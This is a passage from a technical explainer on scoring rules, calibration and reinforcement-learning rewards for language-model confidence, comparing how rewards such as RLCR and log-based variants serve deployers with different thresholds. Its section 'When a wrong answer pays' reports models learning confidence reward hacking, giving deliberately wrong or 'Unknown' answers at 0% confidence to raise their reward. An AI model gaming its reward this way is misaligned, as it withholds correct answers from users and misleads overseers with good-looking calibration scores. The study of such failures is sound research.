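Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove a bound of this kind for every smooth, strictly proper rule whose penalties are convex functions of q. Because the penalties are convex, their slopes can't fall as q rises. The penalty for a wrong answer has slope q w(q), so q w(q) can't fall. The penalty for a right answer has slope −(1 − q)w(q), so (1 − q)w(q) can't rise. These two conditions keep w(θ) below K/(θ(1 − θ)), with K equal to half the weight at 0.5. For the Brier score this gives K = 1, although K = 0.5 is enough.

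A small excess Brier score does not guarantee a small excess log loss. If a model states 100% confidence in an answer whose true probability is 99.9%, its excess Brier score is one in a million, but its excess log loss is infinite. A model with a nearly perfect Brier score can therefore be dangerous for deployers with very high thresholds.

The guarantee is most useful when the excess log loss is close to zero, and a small model family may not allow that. On the path from A to B, the lowest possible excess log loss is 0.0093, which guarantees an excess Brier score of at most 0.0046. The actual excess Brier score is 0.0033, but training with the Brier score would have achieved 0.0020. The guarantee's generality also has a drawback. Painsky and Wornell point out that as a model's confidences approach the truth, its excess log loss can fall more slowly than its excess loss under other rules.

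### The most that one deployer can lose

The bound doesn't cover a single deployer, because the elementary score puts all its weight on one threshold. A weaker bound does. A deployer's excess loss on an answer is never more than |p − q|, the height of the triangle described earlier. The average of |p − q| over many answers is at most the square root of the average of (p − q)², so

a deployer's average excess loss ≤ √(excess Brier score).

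An excess Brier score of 0.0025 thus allows an average loss of up to 0.05, and a deployer's loss can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose every answer has a true probability of 0.70 and the model always states 0.75, which gives an excess Brier score of 0.0025. A deployer with a threshold just under 0.75 acts every time and loses almost 0.05 per answer. Halving the limit requires cutting the excess Brier score to a quarter, so an excess that looks negligible on a leaderboard can still matter a great deal to one deployer.

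Buja and colleagues prove a version for other rules. The square of a deployer's excess loss on an answer is at most 2/m times the rule's excess loss, where m is the rule's lowest weight between p and θ. For log loss, m is at least 4, so an excess log loss of 0.005 again limits the deployer's excess loss to 0.05. A tailored rule with a large weight near the deployer's threshold gives a tighter limit when p is also near that threshold.

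### Training for a group of deployers

Economists have studied the same choice for a forecaster who serves many people, such as one who announces a single probability of rain to a whole city. *Optimal Binary Prediction for Group Decision Making* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2010) proposes *maximum welfare estimation*, which fits the model to give the group the best total outcome. The paper also derives conditions under which the standard methods of maximum likelihood (minimising log loss) and least squares (minimising the Brier score) do this in large samples, even though the model is wrong.

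Under the weighted-sum formula, if a group's thresholds and stakes together give every threshold the same weight, its total excess loss is proportional to the excess Brier score, and least squares is best for the group. If they instead give each threshold θ the weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), maximum likelihood is best. These weights are needed only at thresholds that could fall between a true probability and a stated one.

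Real groups may be far from either case. For example, we can train the adjustable model for both the support desks, with thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8, and the clinics, with thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. The table gives the sum of the two groups' average excess losses, first with equal weights and then with the clinics' losses multiplied by five.

| What training minimises | Both groups equal | Clinics count five times |
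|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0096 | 0.0160 |
| Brier score | 0.0075 | 0.0300 |
| The group's own loss | 0.0056 | 0.0118 |

With equal weights, the best model for the group is A, which sacrifices the clinics, because a partial improvement for them would harm the desks more than it helped the clinics. When the clinics count five times as much, the best model gives confidences of 0.694 and 0.975, close to B. Training on the Brier score or log loss produces neither of these models, though the Brier score comes closer to the first and log loss to the second.

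## Which deployers do the rewards for language-model confidence serve?

A scoring rule's weights can matter for language models, because reinforcement learning on a limited set of questions may stop well before the point where all strictly proper rules agree. The reward also depends on both the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. Training can change both, but a scoring rule covers only the confidence.

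The payoff used earlier for models that rate their own answers covers both. A deployer with threshold θ earns 1 − θ by acting on a right answer, loses θ by acting on a wrong one, and gets nothing by not acting. A reward that sums these payoffs over thresholds with weights w(θ) serves deployers in proportion to those weights. Several of the rewards below have this form, although thresholds don't appear in their formulas.

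### Predicting the next token

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text. At each position in a series of tokens (words or parts of words), it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the log loss for the token that came next.

Choosing among many tokens is equivalent to answering a series of yes-or-no questions: is it the first token on the list, and if not, is it the second, and so on. The log losses on these questions add up to the loss on the token, so each question has the weights of log loss, 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The deployers are imaginary people deciding whether to bet on a token.

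Deployers care about answers, and many different texts can express the same answer. The token losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so the expected excess loss on a text is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of texts and the model's. Grouping texts by the answer they express can't increase this divergence. So if the expected excess loss on a whole text is 0.005, the expected excess log loss on whether the text gives the answer "Paris" is at most 0.005. But an excess of only 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, and a bound that loose is almost useless. The bound also applies only to predictions of what people write, which may be false.

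In practice, answer-level calibration can be better than this argument guarantees. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models trained on next-token prediction became calibrated about the meaning of their answers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward.

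These results are about the probability that a model produces an answer, and the confidence it writes down can be far worse calibrated. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with a range of rewards. Before this training, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), answered 25% of the questions in a mathematics set correctly but stated an average confidence of 95%.

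Token probabilities also mean something different when a model reasons before it answers. By the time the model writes its answer, it has usually settled on one in its reasoning, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 even if the answer is doubtful. Damani and colleagues used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence of a model trained for correctness. Its calibration error was 0.36, almost as bad as that of the model's stated confidence. The token probabilities still ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.72, so a deployer with past data could recalibrate them.

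### Rewards with a single threshold

A deployer with a threshold of zero acts on every answer, gaining 1 if it is right and losing nothing if it is wrong. The usual correctness reward gives the same scores and puts no weight on any higher threshold, so it serves only deployers who accept every answer. The model's stated confidence does not affect this reward. The Qwen 2.5 model that Tan and colleagues trained with it was right on 67% of the mathematics questions but stated an average confidence of 99%.

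A developer can change the threshold by letting the model abstain and penalizing errors, as in the exam with negative marking that Kalai and colleagues propose. For a threshold t, their exam scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). A fixed penalty λ therefore puts all the weight on the threshold λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL, a training method from 2025, sets λ = 1 and so serves deployers with a threshold of 0.5. Reinforced Hesitation, another 2025 method, trains models with different values of λ.

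A model that follows the rule for λ = 1 abstains when its answer has a 40% chance of being right, although the brainstorming tool could have used that answer. The model does answer when the chance is 60%, and if the clinic acts on that answer, the clinic's expected payoff is 0.60 − 0.98 = −0.38. The clinic could discard such answers if the model stated its confidence, but this reward doesn't train it to do so.

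### Correctness minus the Brier score

To serve many thresholds with one model, a developer can have it state a confidence and reward it with the payoffs of all the deployers who would use it. Adding up the payoffs with weights w(θ) gives

reward = b × y − S(q, y), where b = ∫ (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ.

Here S is the scoring rule with the same weights, and the constant b is a bonus for being right. It equals the rule's penalty for stating 0% for a right answer. With the Brier score's constant weight of 2, b is 1, so

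reward = y − (q − y)².

Damani and colleagues use this reward in their method, RLCR ("reinforcement learning with calibration rewards"). They present it as a correctness reward plus a calibration term. It also equals twice the average payoff of deployers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and who all have the same stakes, C + M.

Under RLCR, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns an expected reward of p². Raising p from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 0.03 to that reward, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases. RLCR gives much less credit for progress on questions the model usually gets wrong, because few deployers would act on those answers.

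As with scoring rules, the deployers' thresholds are spread evenly only on the scale where C + M is the same for everyone. If a right answer is instead worth 1 to every deployer, the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q equals the share of deployers with thresholds below q. On that scale, only one deployer in 2,500 has a threshold above the clinic's 0.98.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. On the ordinary version of the test, RLCR had an accuracy of 62.1% and a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for correctness-only training. Its average reward, accuracy minus the Brier score, was 0.41 instead of 0.26. On six other data sets, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-trained model and 0.40 for the original one. RLCR is therefore a large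 improvement for deployers in general, but they still can't assume its confidence is accurate on unfamiliar questions.

The same experiments include a direct comparison of training weights. Damani and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict which of the correctness-trained model's answers were right, one with log loss and the other with the Brier score. On HotpotQA both had a Brier score of 0.22, as one would expect from flexible models with plenty of data. On the six other data sets, the classifier trained with log loss had the better Brier score, 0.27 against 0.32. The choice of weights seems to matter more where neither classifier is close to the true probabilities, though a single pair of classifiers can't show that log loss generally transfers better.

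### When a wrong answer pays

Suppose a developer uses the Brier score to reward a model's stated confidence and gives no bonus for correct answers. A model with a 70% chance of answering correctly receives an average reward of −0.21 if it states 70% confidence. If it answers "Unknown" and states 0% confidence, it receives 0, the highest possible reward. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*.

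To see when it pays, write f(q) for the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) for a wrong one. An honest model expects

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

The slope of V is f(p) − g(p), because a small change in q has no effect on the expected reward when q is already at its best value. Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence rises, so the slope never falls. If f(0) is at least g(0), V never falls, and the model never gains by making its answer worse. If f(0) is smaller than g(0), V falls at first, and a model with a low chance of being right can earn a higher expected reward by making sure its answer is wrong.

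In terms of the weights, the bonus for a right answer must be at least b, which is exactly what summing deployers' payoffs gives. A larger bonus is like extra weight on the deployer who accepts every answer, and a smaller one is like negative weight. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward that is safe in this sense is, up to a constant, a sum of payoffs over thresholds plus such an extra bonus.

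Doubling the Brier term in RLCR raises the required bonus to 2. "Brier-2" keeps the bonus at 1, so the honest expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. For log loss, b is infinite, so no bonus is large enough. This is why Damani and colleagues' guarantee covers only bounded scoring rules. With log loss and a bonus of 1 ("Log-1"), deliberate errors earn a higher expected reward than honest answers when p is below about 0.65.

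Tan and colleagues tested these predictions with Qwen 2.5 on their own modified version of HotpotQA. Hard questions lack both relevant sources, medium ones lack one, and easy ones have both.

| Reward | Errors pay when p is below | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | never | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
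| Brier-2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Log-1 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Brier score or log loss alone | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The losses are proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. In the last training step with Brier-2, the model gave a company's name in all eight attempts at one question, with 60% to 70% confidence. On another, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar six times with 0% confidence and guessed "Hog" twice, with 60% and 70% confidence.

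Models don't always learn to exploit the loophole during training. On the mathematics data set BigMath, the same model kept nearly all its accuracy under Brier-2, even on the hardest third of the problems, where it was right only 32% of the time. On DeepMath, another mathematics data set, its accuracy fell to almost zero under both Brier-2 and Log-1. On the modified HotpotQA, Gemma 4 (E2B) gave up many answers under Brier-2 but hardly any under Log-1, although Log-1 gives a stronger incentive to do so.

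The usual calibration measures can make this failure look like a success. On the full modified HotpotQA, the Log-1 model had a Brier score of 0.04 and an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.20 and 0.75 for the model trained with correctness minus the Brier score. But the Log-1 model answered only 9.5% of the questions correctly, while the other model answered 41.7% correctly. The model trained on log loss alone had a Brier score of 0.0001 and no right answers. These two log-loss models are real examples of the useless model that dominates a Murphy diagram. Accuracy minus the Brier score correctly ranks the Log-1 model lower, at 0.05 against 0.21 for the model trained with correctness minus the Brier score.

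Giving up hurts only some deployers. If a model abstains only when its chance of being right is below one half, the support desk and the clinic lose nothing, since they would have discarded those answers. The brainstorming tool loses every answer with a 20% to 50% chance of being right. A developer might even want this behaviour. Tan and colleagues describe how to produce it by subtracting a constant from each of the two rewards, so that V is lowest at a chosen probability. But the model still gains from deliberate errors at some probabilities above that point. For Brier-2, V is lowest at 0.25, but the model gains from deliberate errors until its chance of being right reaches 0.50.

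### Log rewards and a chosen prior

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026) trains stated confidence with log loss and clips the confidence to keep the penalty finite. The weights are 1/(θ(1 − θ)) between the clipping points and zero outside them. Tan and colleagues point out that the method treats accuracy as secondary. A reward like this is safe if training adjusts only the confidence, but the model stopped answering when Tan and colleagues applied log loss to the whole output.

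Wu and colleagues, some of them at ByteDance, instead start from the deployers. They rescale Kalai and colleagues' payoff to stay between −1 and 1, then average it over a distribution of thresholds that the developer chooses, called the *prior*. At each threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. This payoff is twice the one on the scale used here, plus a term the model can't affect.

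With a uniform prior, the average is 2qy − q², which is the RLCR reward written differently. For their second prior, Wu and colleagues want to emphasise both deployers who accept almost anything and those who demand near certainty. They use a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, and get

- right answer: ln(q/ε) / L,
- wrong answer: ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) / L,

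with L = ln((1 − ε)/ε) and q clipped to the same range. Both rewards are 0 at the lowest confidence, so deliberate errors don't pay.

The rescaling affects which deployers the reward serves. Without it, averaging Kalai and colleagues' original payoff uniformly over thresholds, with a right answer worth 1 at every threshold, would give q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call this reward the "Brier-log hybrid" and credit it to *BAS*, a 2026 paper on evaluating confidence. It equals 1 for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the scoring rule derived earlier from average net benefit. The table compares the three rewards, with ε = 0.01 for the log reward.

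| Reward | Right, 0.20 | Right, 0.70 | Right, 0.98 | Wrong, 0.20 | Wrong, 0.70 | Wrong, 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, rescaled payoff | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.00 | −0.04 | −0.49 | −0.96 |
| Truncated log prior | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.85 |
| Uniform prior, original payoff | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.50 | −2.93 |

The log reward gives 0.65 for a right answer at 20% confidence because it puts so much weight on very low thresholds. Only the third reward penalizes a wrong answer at 98% confidence much more than it rewards a right one.

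Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with this approach, after an attempt to put the threshold in the prompt had failed. They measured the ratio of right to wrong answers among those deployers would accept, averaging the counts evenly over all thresholds, and compared it with the ratio when every answer is accepted. The logarithm of the improvement was 0.81 on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, against 0.21 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which the training didn't cover, the trained model's calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The improvement in the ratio compares each model with itself, so a small model can score higher than a large one if its confidence better identifies which answers to discard, while still giving deployers fewer right answers.

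Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence that the model doesn't state. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward. With a correctness reward, the critic minimises a Brier score, whose weights are constant too. The critic's prediction was a strong baseline and needs no change to the reward.

Tan and colleagues' experiments allow a closer comparison of the Brier and log rewards. Their log version, a bonus of 1 minus 0.19 times log loss, is almost identical to Wu and colleagues' reward with ε near 0.005. On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 had nearly the same accuracy with the log reward (41.9%) as with the Brier reward (41.7%), but a larger calibration error (0.104 against 0.064). Across six combinations of model and data set, the log reward gave higher accuracy in five and worse calibration in five. (In a seventh, many responses broke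 the required format.)

The weights suggest a reason. With a bonus of 1, the multiplier on log loss has to be small so that a model can't gain reward by making deliberate errors. The log reward's weight is then only 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5, and it stays below the Brier score's weight of 2 from about 0.11 to 0.89. With a fixed bonus, giving more weight to deployers with extreme thresholds means giving less to those with thresholds in the middle, where a model that is often unsure should state most of its confidences.

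### Eight rewards on one scale

Tan and colleagues also ranked eight rewards by how much overconfidence each should produce, from most to least. Two families of rewards with a parameter k fill the gaps between the correctness-only reward, the RLCR reward (called "Brier-1" in their paper) and the hybrid.

The weight at a threshold θ is the slope of the right-answer reward at q = θ, divided by 1 − θ. The hybrid's reward is q, which has slope 1, so its weight is 1/(1 − θ). For "Overconfidence-k", the slope is proportional to (1 − q)/(1 + kq), so the weight is proportional to 1/(1 + kθ). The weight for "Underconfidence-k" is the mirror image of this. The last three columns give the weights at the thresholds of the brainstorming tool, the support desk and the clinic.

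| Reward | Weight proportional to | At 0.20 | At 0.70 | At 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | zero above θ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1/(1 + 1000θ) | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 1/(1 + 4θ) | 2.20 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 1/(1 + θ) | 2.16 | 1.52 | 1.31 |
| Brier-1 | constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 1/(1 + (1 − θ)) | 1.81 | 2.51 | 3.19 |
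| Underconfidence-4 | 1/(1 + 4(1 − θ)) | 1.59 | 3.04 | 6.20 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − θ) | 1.25 | 3.33 | 50 |

From top to bottom, the rewards put less weight on undemanding deployers and more on demanding ones. The hybrid gives the clinic 25 times as much weight as Brier-1 does. But if a right answer is worth 1 to every deployer, the hybrid weights all thresholds equally, and the other seven rewards favour undemanding deployers.

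The names refer to which error has the larger penalty. If the true probability is 0.80, the hybrid penalizes stating 0.90 by 0.039 and stating 0.70 by 0.019, so a model unsure of the exact probability does better to aim low. Under Overconfidence-4, the penalties are 0.0044 and 0.0050, so the model does slightly better to aim high.

All the rewards except correctness-only are strictly proper, so a perfectly trained model would be calibrated under any of them. The next table shows the actual results as average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

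| Reward | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 57 | 55 | 38 | 59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 9 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | −3 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Brier-1 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
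| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | −3 | 5 | 18 | 2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the biases tend to follow the predicted order. This is clear at the top of the table, where the first two rewards leave the models badly overconfident. There is no reliable order from Brier-1 downwards, and Qwen 3 was more overconfident with the hybrid than with Brier-1.

Slow correction may explain the top of the table better than a preference for high confidence. The untrained models state very high confidences, and training corrects a confidence more slowly where the weight is low. At a confidence of 0.95, the weight is 0.18 under Overconfidence-1000, 2 under Brier-1 and 20 under the hybrid. A reward with very little weight at high confidences leaves most of the initial overconfidence in place when training stops.

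Putting too much weight on high thresholds, such as the clinic's, can also leave every deployer with fewer correct answers. On easy DeepMath questions, Qwen 2.5 reached an accuracy of 0.53 with the correctness reward, 0.51 with Brier-1 and 0.33 with the hybrid, even though the hybrid doesn't reward deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties at high confidence favour the model's low-confidence responses early in training, and that because these are less often correct, the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from. On BigMath, though, the hybrid lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

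Small differences in these tables may be noise. In some runs on the modified HotpotQA, the average confidence settled near 10%, although the model's written explanations expressed great confidence. The model had apparently used a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues repeated those runs and used the new results.

Their confidence format also limits how well any reward can serve the clinic. The model states a whole number from 0 to 100, which they convert to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. The highest confidence is about 99.5%, so no weighting of the rewards can train the model to distinguish 99.5% from 99.99%.

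### Rewards that aren't sums of payoffs

Some newer rewards add terms that make them no longer correspond to particular deployers. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second confidence, r, that its reasoning is correct. Its reward is the RLCR reward minus a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong.

These terms make the reward improper for the answer's confidence. With the same multiplier λ for both, and a model that chooses q and r to get the highest expected reward, the best confidence is

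q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)),

which is always below p unless p is 0 or 1. With λ = 1, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets a confidence of 58%. If the deployers take these confidences at face value, the brainstorming tool acts only when the true probability is above 24%, the support desk above 81% and the clinic above 99%.

Yet RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR in Lee and Lee's tests. After training on mathematics with RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.17 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.31 for a version of Wu and colleagues' method. Understating confidence may help by offsetting some of the overconfidence that models show on unfamiliar questions. If so, the benefit would shrink as models become better calibrated, and the support desk would start to withhold answers it should send.

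Lee and Lee also found that RLCR can reduce accuracy, although in theory it shouldn't. On the mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 59.5% accuracy with correctness-only training, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. For Qwen3-8B, the three figures were within a percentage point of each other.

A deployer can work out the weights only if the developer publishes the reward. TypeSafe sells Jev, a model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. According to *Narrow Decision Models*, TypeSafe calls its objective "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the method. A clinic that wants to know how well Jev serves a 98% threshold therefore has to measure its payoff at that threshold on its own questions.

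## Can one model serve every deployer?

A developer has to choose how to weight deployers only when a gain for one means a loss for another. The developer can try to avoid that choice by training the model to report a single confidence that every deployer can safely act on, or by putting the deployer's threshold in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer or abstain.

### What calibration guarantees

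Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.75 for a group of answers, but only 65% of them are right. The support desk sends them all because its threshold is 0.70. If it always treated 0.75 as 0.65, it would hold those answers back and lose 0.05 less per answer. A deployer's *swap regret* is the most it could reduce its loss by consistently treating some stated confidences as others. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals the gain from calibrating the model.

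*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision maker who takes its confidence at face value has any swap regret, whatever their actions and payoffs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee of "no surprises", meaning that a deployer's average loss equals the average loss it expected.

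Both guarantees concern only what a deployer can do with the confidence it sees. The model from earlier that marks every answer 50% satisfies both but is useless to all three deployers. Calibration over all questions also doesn't imply calibration on the questions one deployer asks. A model can be calibrated overall but overconfident about medicine and underconfident about sport, and the clinic asks only about medicine.

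### U-calibration

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weaker requirement, that no deployer should do worse by following the forecasts than by following the base rate. A deployer's regret is its loss with the forecasts minus its loss with a constant forecast equal to the base rate. The *U-calibration error* is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule, which makes it the largest regret of any decision maker with bounded payoffs.

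A good Brier score doesn't ensure that this error is low. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of all events happen, and a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, and their average elementary score is 0.10 at every threshold. With the constant forecast, the average loss would be 0.15 for the support desk, 0.10 for the brainstorming tool and only 0.01 for the clinic, because the clinic would never act. The clinic's loss is therefore ten times as large with the forecaster who has the better Brier score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded proper rule avoids this problem.

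They also show that checking only the single-threshold rules gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two. On a Murphy diagram, this means finding where the model's curve rises furthest above the tent-shaped line of a deployer who knows only the base rate.

When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, any deployer's regret is at most four times the calibration error, so good calibration is sufficient to serve every deployer, but it isn't necessary. Suppose a model always forecasts 50%, and each forecast is then moved towards the outcome by a tiny amount, different every time. No deployer is worse off after this change, but the calibration error is nearly one half, because each stated probability now occurs only once and so has an observed frequency of 0% or 100%.

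Low U-calibration error is a weaker requirement than low calibration error, and it is also easier to meet. Over a sequence of T events that an adversary chose in advance, Kleinberg and colleagues' method keeps the expected U-calibration error to the order of √T, the usual rate for a single known deployer. No method can guarantee a total calibration error that grows more slowly than T^0.528. Not knowing who the deployer is therefore adds almost nothing to the error, but the benchmark is easy to meet, since even a constant forecast of the base rate has a U-calibration error of zero.

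### Measuring calibration by its cost

Expected calibration error doesn't measure what a deployer loses. Suppose a model's stated confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are all 0.05 too high. A deployer then makes the wrong choice only on the 5% of answers whose stated confidence is just above its threshold, and loses about 0.00125 per answer, averaged over all answers. In the earlier example of a model that always states 0.75 for a true 0.70, the calibration error is also 0.05, but the worst-off deployer loses almost 0.05 per answer, about forty times as much.

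In *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Hu and Wu proposed a measure that reflects this difference, called *calibration decision loss*. It is the largest swap regret of any decision maker whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It equals the loss from miscalibration at the worst threshold, to within a factor of two.

Nobody can estimate this loss reliably from a test set. Bairaktari and colleagues imagine a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread continuously between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample each confidence occurs only once, so with hindsight one could replace it with 0 or 1 to match the outcome. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, although the true loss is zero.

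Researchers have found two ways around this. Gopalan and colleagues allow only rereadings that never reverse the order of two confidences, which makes the loss measurable. They also prove that the standard recalibration method, which pools neighbouring confidences, comes close to the best such rereading for every bounded proper rule at once, so a developer who uses it doesn't need to choose weights for that step.

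Bairaktari and colleagues allow every rereading but have the deployer randomly round the confidence to a neighbouring point on a grid and act on the rounded value. Halving the estimation error of their measure, SCDL, takes roughly four times as much data, compared with eight times for binned calibration error. A deployer's swap regret is at most four times SCDL, so an SCDL of 0.01 allows a regret of up to 0.04. That is four times what the clinic in Kleinberg and colleagues' example would lose by never acting. Because the bound is the same for every deployer, it is weakest for those with extreme thresholds.

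### Omniprediction

A confidence that is safe to act on may still contain little information. *Omnipredictors* (2021) adds a more demanding benchmark. Given a class of competing models and a set of losses, an *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that does nearly as well, for each loss, as the best model in the class *for that loss*. The user only has to convert its probability into the best action for their own loss. As *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) explains, the user can therefore choose the loss after training, without retraining.

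Models A and B show how this can remove a trade-off. A gives the true probability for the weaker answers (0.60) and B for the better ones (0.98), so a developer restricted to the family between them must favour either the support desks or the clinics. An omnipredictor has to match A at the desks' thresholds and B at the clinics', which it can do by giving 0.60 for the weaker answers and 0.98 for the better ones. No model in the family gives both values, but an omnipredictor doesn't have to belong to the family it is compared with.

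The original construction uses *multicalibration*, which requires calibration both overall and within many overlapping groups of cases. Multicalibration would also help with the clinic's medical questions, but it needs a lot of data. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, study how much data it takes to serve every bounded proper rule. They use the weighted-sum theorem to reduce the problem to elementary scores.

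If the competitors include every possible model, the predictor has to learn the true probabilities. With ten input features and only smoothness assumed, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data. If the competitors come from a limited class, the best methods need about four times as much, the same as for training on a single loss. Methods that rely on multicalibration can need closer to six times as much. Earlier methods that reached the best rate produced complicated, randomized predictors, but Gibbs and Tibshirani found a method that produces a deterministic one.

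They suggest using such a predictor to estimate the probability that a language model's output contains an error, but they tested it only on simulated data and sales forecasts. The theory also assumes the predicted event is fixed, so it doesn't cover training that changes a language model's answers as well as its confidence.

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) train language models to give a single confidence score that serves several error tolerances. Their method, CARE, pools answers to many questions and, for each tolerated error rate, finds the confidence cut-off that accepts the most answers within that rate. It then rewards right answers for being above the cut-off and wrong answers for being below it. On mathematics, a deployer who tolerates at most 5% errors could accept 42.4% of answers with CARE, compared with 0.8% with RLCR, which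 uses the correctness-minus-Brier reward. Accuracy was 73.1% with both methods.

That is a large gain in ranking, but like a cost curve, it assumes the best cut-off is chosen in hindsight. CARE's cut-off reward also isn't proper. For a fixed cut-off, the expected reward is highest when the model reports 100% confidence if its answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0% otherwise. Separate rewards for varied confidences work against this. A deployer without past data should therefore be wary of taking the confidence numbers at face value.

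### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Telling an existing model the stakes has had mixed results. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even where always abstaining would have scored better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had more success by stating a confidence threshold instead of a penalty, but the results depended heavily on the wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases, 13 made it abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

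Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model to adjust how often it abstained to a threshold in the prompt, before they turned to stated confidence. They drew a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 for each training question, put it in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty from Kalai and colleagues' exam. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold. Even at a threshold of zero, where it had no reason to abstain, it abstained too often and was less accurate than a model trained the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once.

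Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per question when errors were not penalized and −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points per error. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. No model scored best at every penalty. They also trained a single model with varying penalties in the prompt, and it responded to them in the right direction, but only weakly.

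*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which forces a model to specialise in one attitude to risk. If that were right, putting the threshold in the prompt could never serve everyone well. He and colleagues argue instead that the training algorithm was at fault.

### How the threshold signal disappeared

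Wu and colleagues used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

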